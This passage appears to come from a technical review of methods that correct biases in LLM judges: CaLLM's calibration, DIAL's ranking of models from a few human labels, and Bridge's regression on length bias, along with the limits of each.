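Length control did not beat the best of the other earlier methods on any dataset. CaLLM gained 4.6 points on average over the uncorrected judge and had the highest accuracy on every dataset except MT-Bench, where three other methods tied with it.

CaLLM's gain over the uncorrected judge appears slightly overstated. Standard temperature scaling cannot move a confidence across 50%, so it should not change any verdict, yet accuracy is one or two points higher with it than without it on every dataset. The difference may come from how the calculation treats a confidence of exactly 50%. CaLLM's average gain over temperature scaling is about 3 points.

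With embeddings and thousands of human verdicts, MCGrad can also learn to predict directly which answers people like, much as a reward model does, so the remaining gain may not come from removing bias. The seven-point rise on RewardBench could come from getting better at recognizing correct answers. Fitting the same trees to the embeddings without the judge's confidence would show how much the judge contributes, but the comparison doesn't include this control. The source of the gain matters more to someone who wants to know whether the judge's biases are gone than to a user who only wants accurate verdicts.

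The results held up with a weaker judge, Qwen 2.5-7B. CaLLM had the lowest error in 10 of 12 comparisons, and accuracy on RewardBench rose to 84%, compared with 80% for the best earlier method. CaLLM also does not need the judge's internal states. It reached 91% on RewardBench with embeddings from a separate small model, so a user could apply it to a closed judge that returns only text.

### Ranking models with a few hundred labels

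*DIAL* needs far fewer labels because it estimates scores for the models being compared and does not correct single verdicts. It models the log-odds that judge k prefers model i to model j as:

log-odds = sₖᵢ − sₖⱼ ± bₖ

The s terms are the scores that the judge's verdicts imply for the two models. The slot preference bₖ has a plus sign when model i comes first and a minus sign when it comes second. After removing the slot preference, DIAL splits the judges' scores into a consensus score μ for each model and patterns of disagreement. Its simplest version assumes that human scores are a multiple of the consensus:

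human score of model i = c × μᵢ

With 20 models, estimating the human scores from human votes alone means estimating 19 numbers, because only differences between scores matter. With the assumption, only one number, c, must be estimated. With n human comparisons, this reduces the expected excess prediction error from sampling from about 19/(2n) to 1/(2n). If the assumption is wrong, however, it adds an error that more labels cannot reduce.

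Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number does not change their order, so in this version the ranking comes entirely from the judges. The human labels only determine how far apart the models' scores are. The approach is accurate only if the judges' shared ranking is already close to the human one.

An adaptive version fits both kinds of data together by minimizing:

prediction error on human verdicts + w × prediction error on judge verdicts

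DIAL chooses the weight w by estimating how well each fit would predict a held-out human verdict. In this method, the human labels can change the ranking.

The researchers collected more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges on three datasets. For the 20 models in Chatbot Arena, the fixed-consensus and adaptive versions both produced rankings that agreed well with a separate human ranking, even with few labels. Human votes alone gave usable scores in every test only when there were at least 800 labels. When judge verdicts were plentiful, the adaptive version was little better than the fixed one. When the researchers kept only 2,000 verdicts, more human labels improved the adaptive version's ranking but hardly changed the fixed version's.

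The shared consensus can still be wrong for part of the data. About 11% of the Chatbot Arena prompts were not in English. With enough labels, a statistical test rejected the overall consensus for these prompts in every usable split, but did not reject a consensus fitted to them separately. CaLLM's approach is designed to find this kind of error, where a ranking looks right overall but is wrong for one group.

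### Modelling how judges differ from people

*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* corrects individual judgments with a regression. Its method, Bridge, assumes that people respond to a hidden score, Z_human, and that the judge responds to:

Z_judge = β × Z_human + γ × X

X contains measured features such as length, β is the strength of the judge's response to what people value, and γ is how much more the judge rewards each feature than people do. Bridge first converts the judge's probabilities into Z_judge. With two possible verdicts, this is simply the log-odds. It then fits the other quantities to the human labels using ordinal logistic regression, which handles ordered outcomes such as a loss, a tie and a win. The correction is:

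Z_human = (Z_judge − γ × X) / β

Suppose β = 1.7 and γ = 0.4, and the judge gives 70%, or log-odds of 0.85, to an answer one unit longer than its rival. The corrected log-odds are (0.85 − 0.4) / 1.7, or 0.26, which gives 57%. If the two answers were equally long, the corrected result would be 62%.

The researchers tested Bridge with 20 to 320 human labels, six judges and two datasets. Averaged over the judges, it improved accuracy, probability calibration and prediction error compared with the raw judgments, and it matched or beat an ordinary logistic regression. But they left out X, because γ is hard to estimate from so few labels. Without X, Bridge uses only the judge's own output, so it would have changed both answers in the example to 62%. The results therefore don't show that Bridge can remove length bias with so few labels.

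Estimating γ took many more labels, which came from 5,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons and nearly 2,800 scored answers in BigGen Bench, a test of varied writing and reasoning tasks. On both datasets, all six judges rewarded length less than people did.

The size of this effect is uncertain because the model assumes the judge's score has no random error. If people prefer longer answers and the judge's score is noisy, length will help predict the human verdict even when the judge gives length the same weight as people do. The regression would then produce a negative γ. The researchers describe their estimates as associations because they did not experimentally vary answer length.

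### Rare groups, new models and imperfect labels

CaLLM protects rare groups the least. For a named group in a single band, the theoretical limit is proportional to one over the square root of the group's share of the pairs, so the limit for a group with 1% of the pairs is five times as large as for one with 25%. On MT-Bench, a 1% group would also have only about six labels to learn a correction from.

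The cross-validation also does not show how CaLLM performs on a model it has no labels for, because it kept prompts separate but let the same models appear in both the fitting and the test data. Li found that judges' error rates differ widely between coding agents, which is a reason to expect problems with new models.

CaLLM also reproduces systematic errors in the human labels. Suppose people in some group prefer a confident but wrong answer 70% of the time, while the judge gives that answer only 40% confidence. CaLLM would raise the confidence to 70% and switch the verdict to the wrong answer. This would increase agreement with humans but reduce factual accuracy. Random labeling errors do less harm. If people record the opposite of their preference 10% of the time, a true preference rate of 80% appears as 74%, which lowers the confidence but doesn't change the verdict. Of the five datasets,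 only RewardBench has labels that people checked for correctness.

Finally, a gap within a group does not show what caused it. The judge may overrate long answers because they are long, or because most of them answer math questions that the judge cannot check. CaLLM would apply the same correction in both cases, but shortening the answers would change the verdicts only in the first.

A judge can also have a real preference for one slot without any gap between its confidence and its accuracy. The judge that picked the first slot on 80 of 100 prompts had confidence that matched its accuracy, so by CaLLM's definition it has no bias over the whole set. Grouping the pairs by which model came first would reveal a gap mainly if one model was usually better. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* states that well-calibrated scores by definition have no position bias relative to people. This is true of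 the judge's average probability, which is one half, but not of its verdicts.
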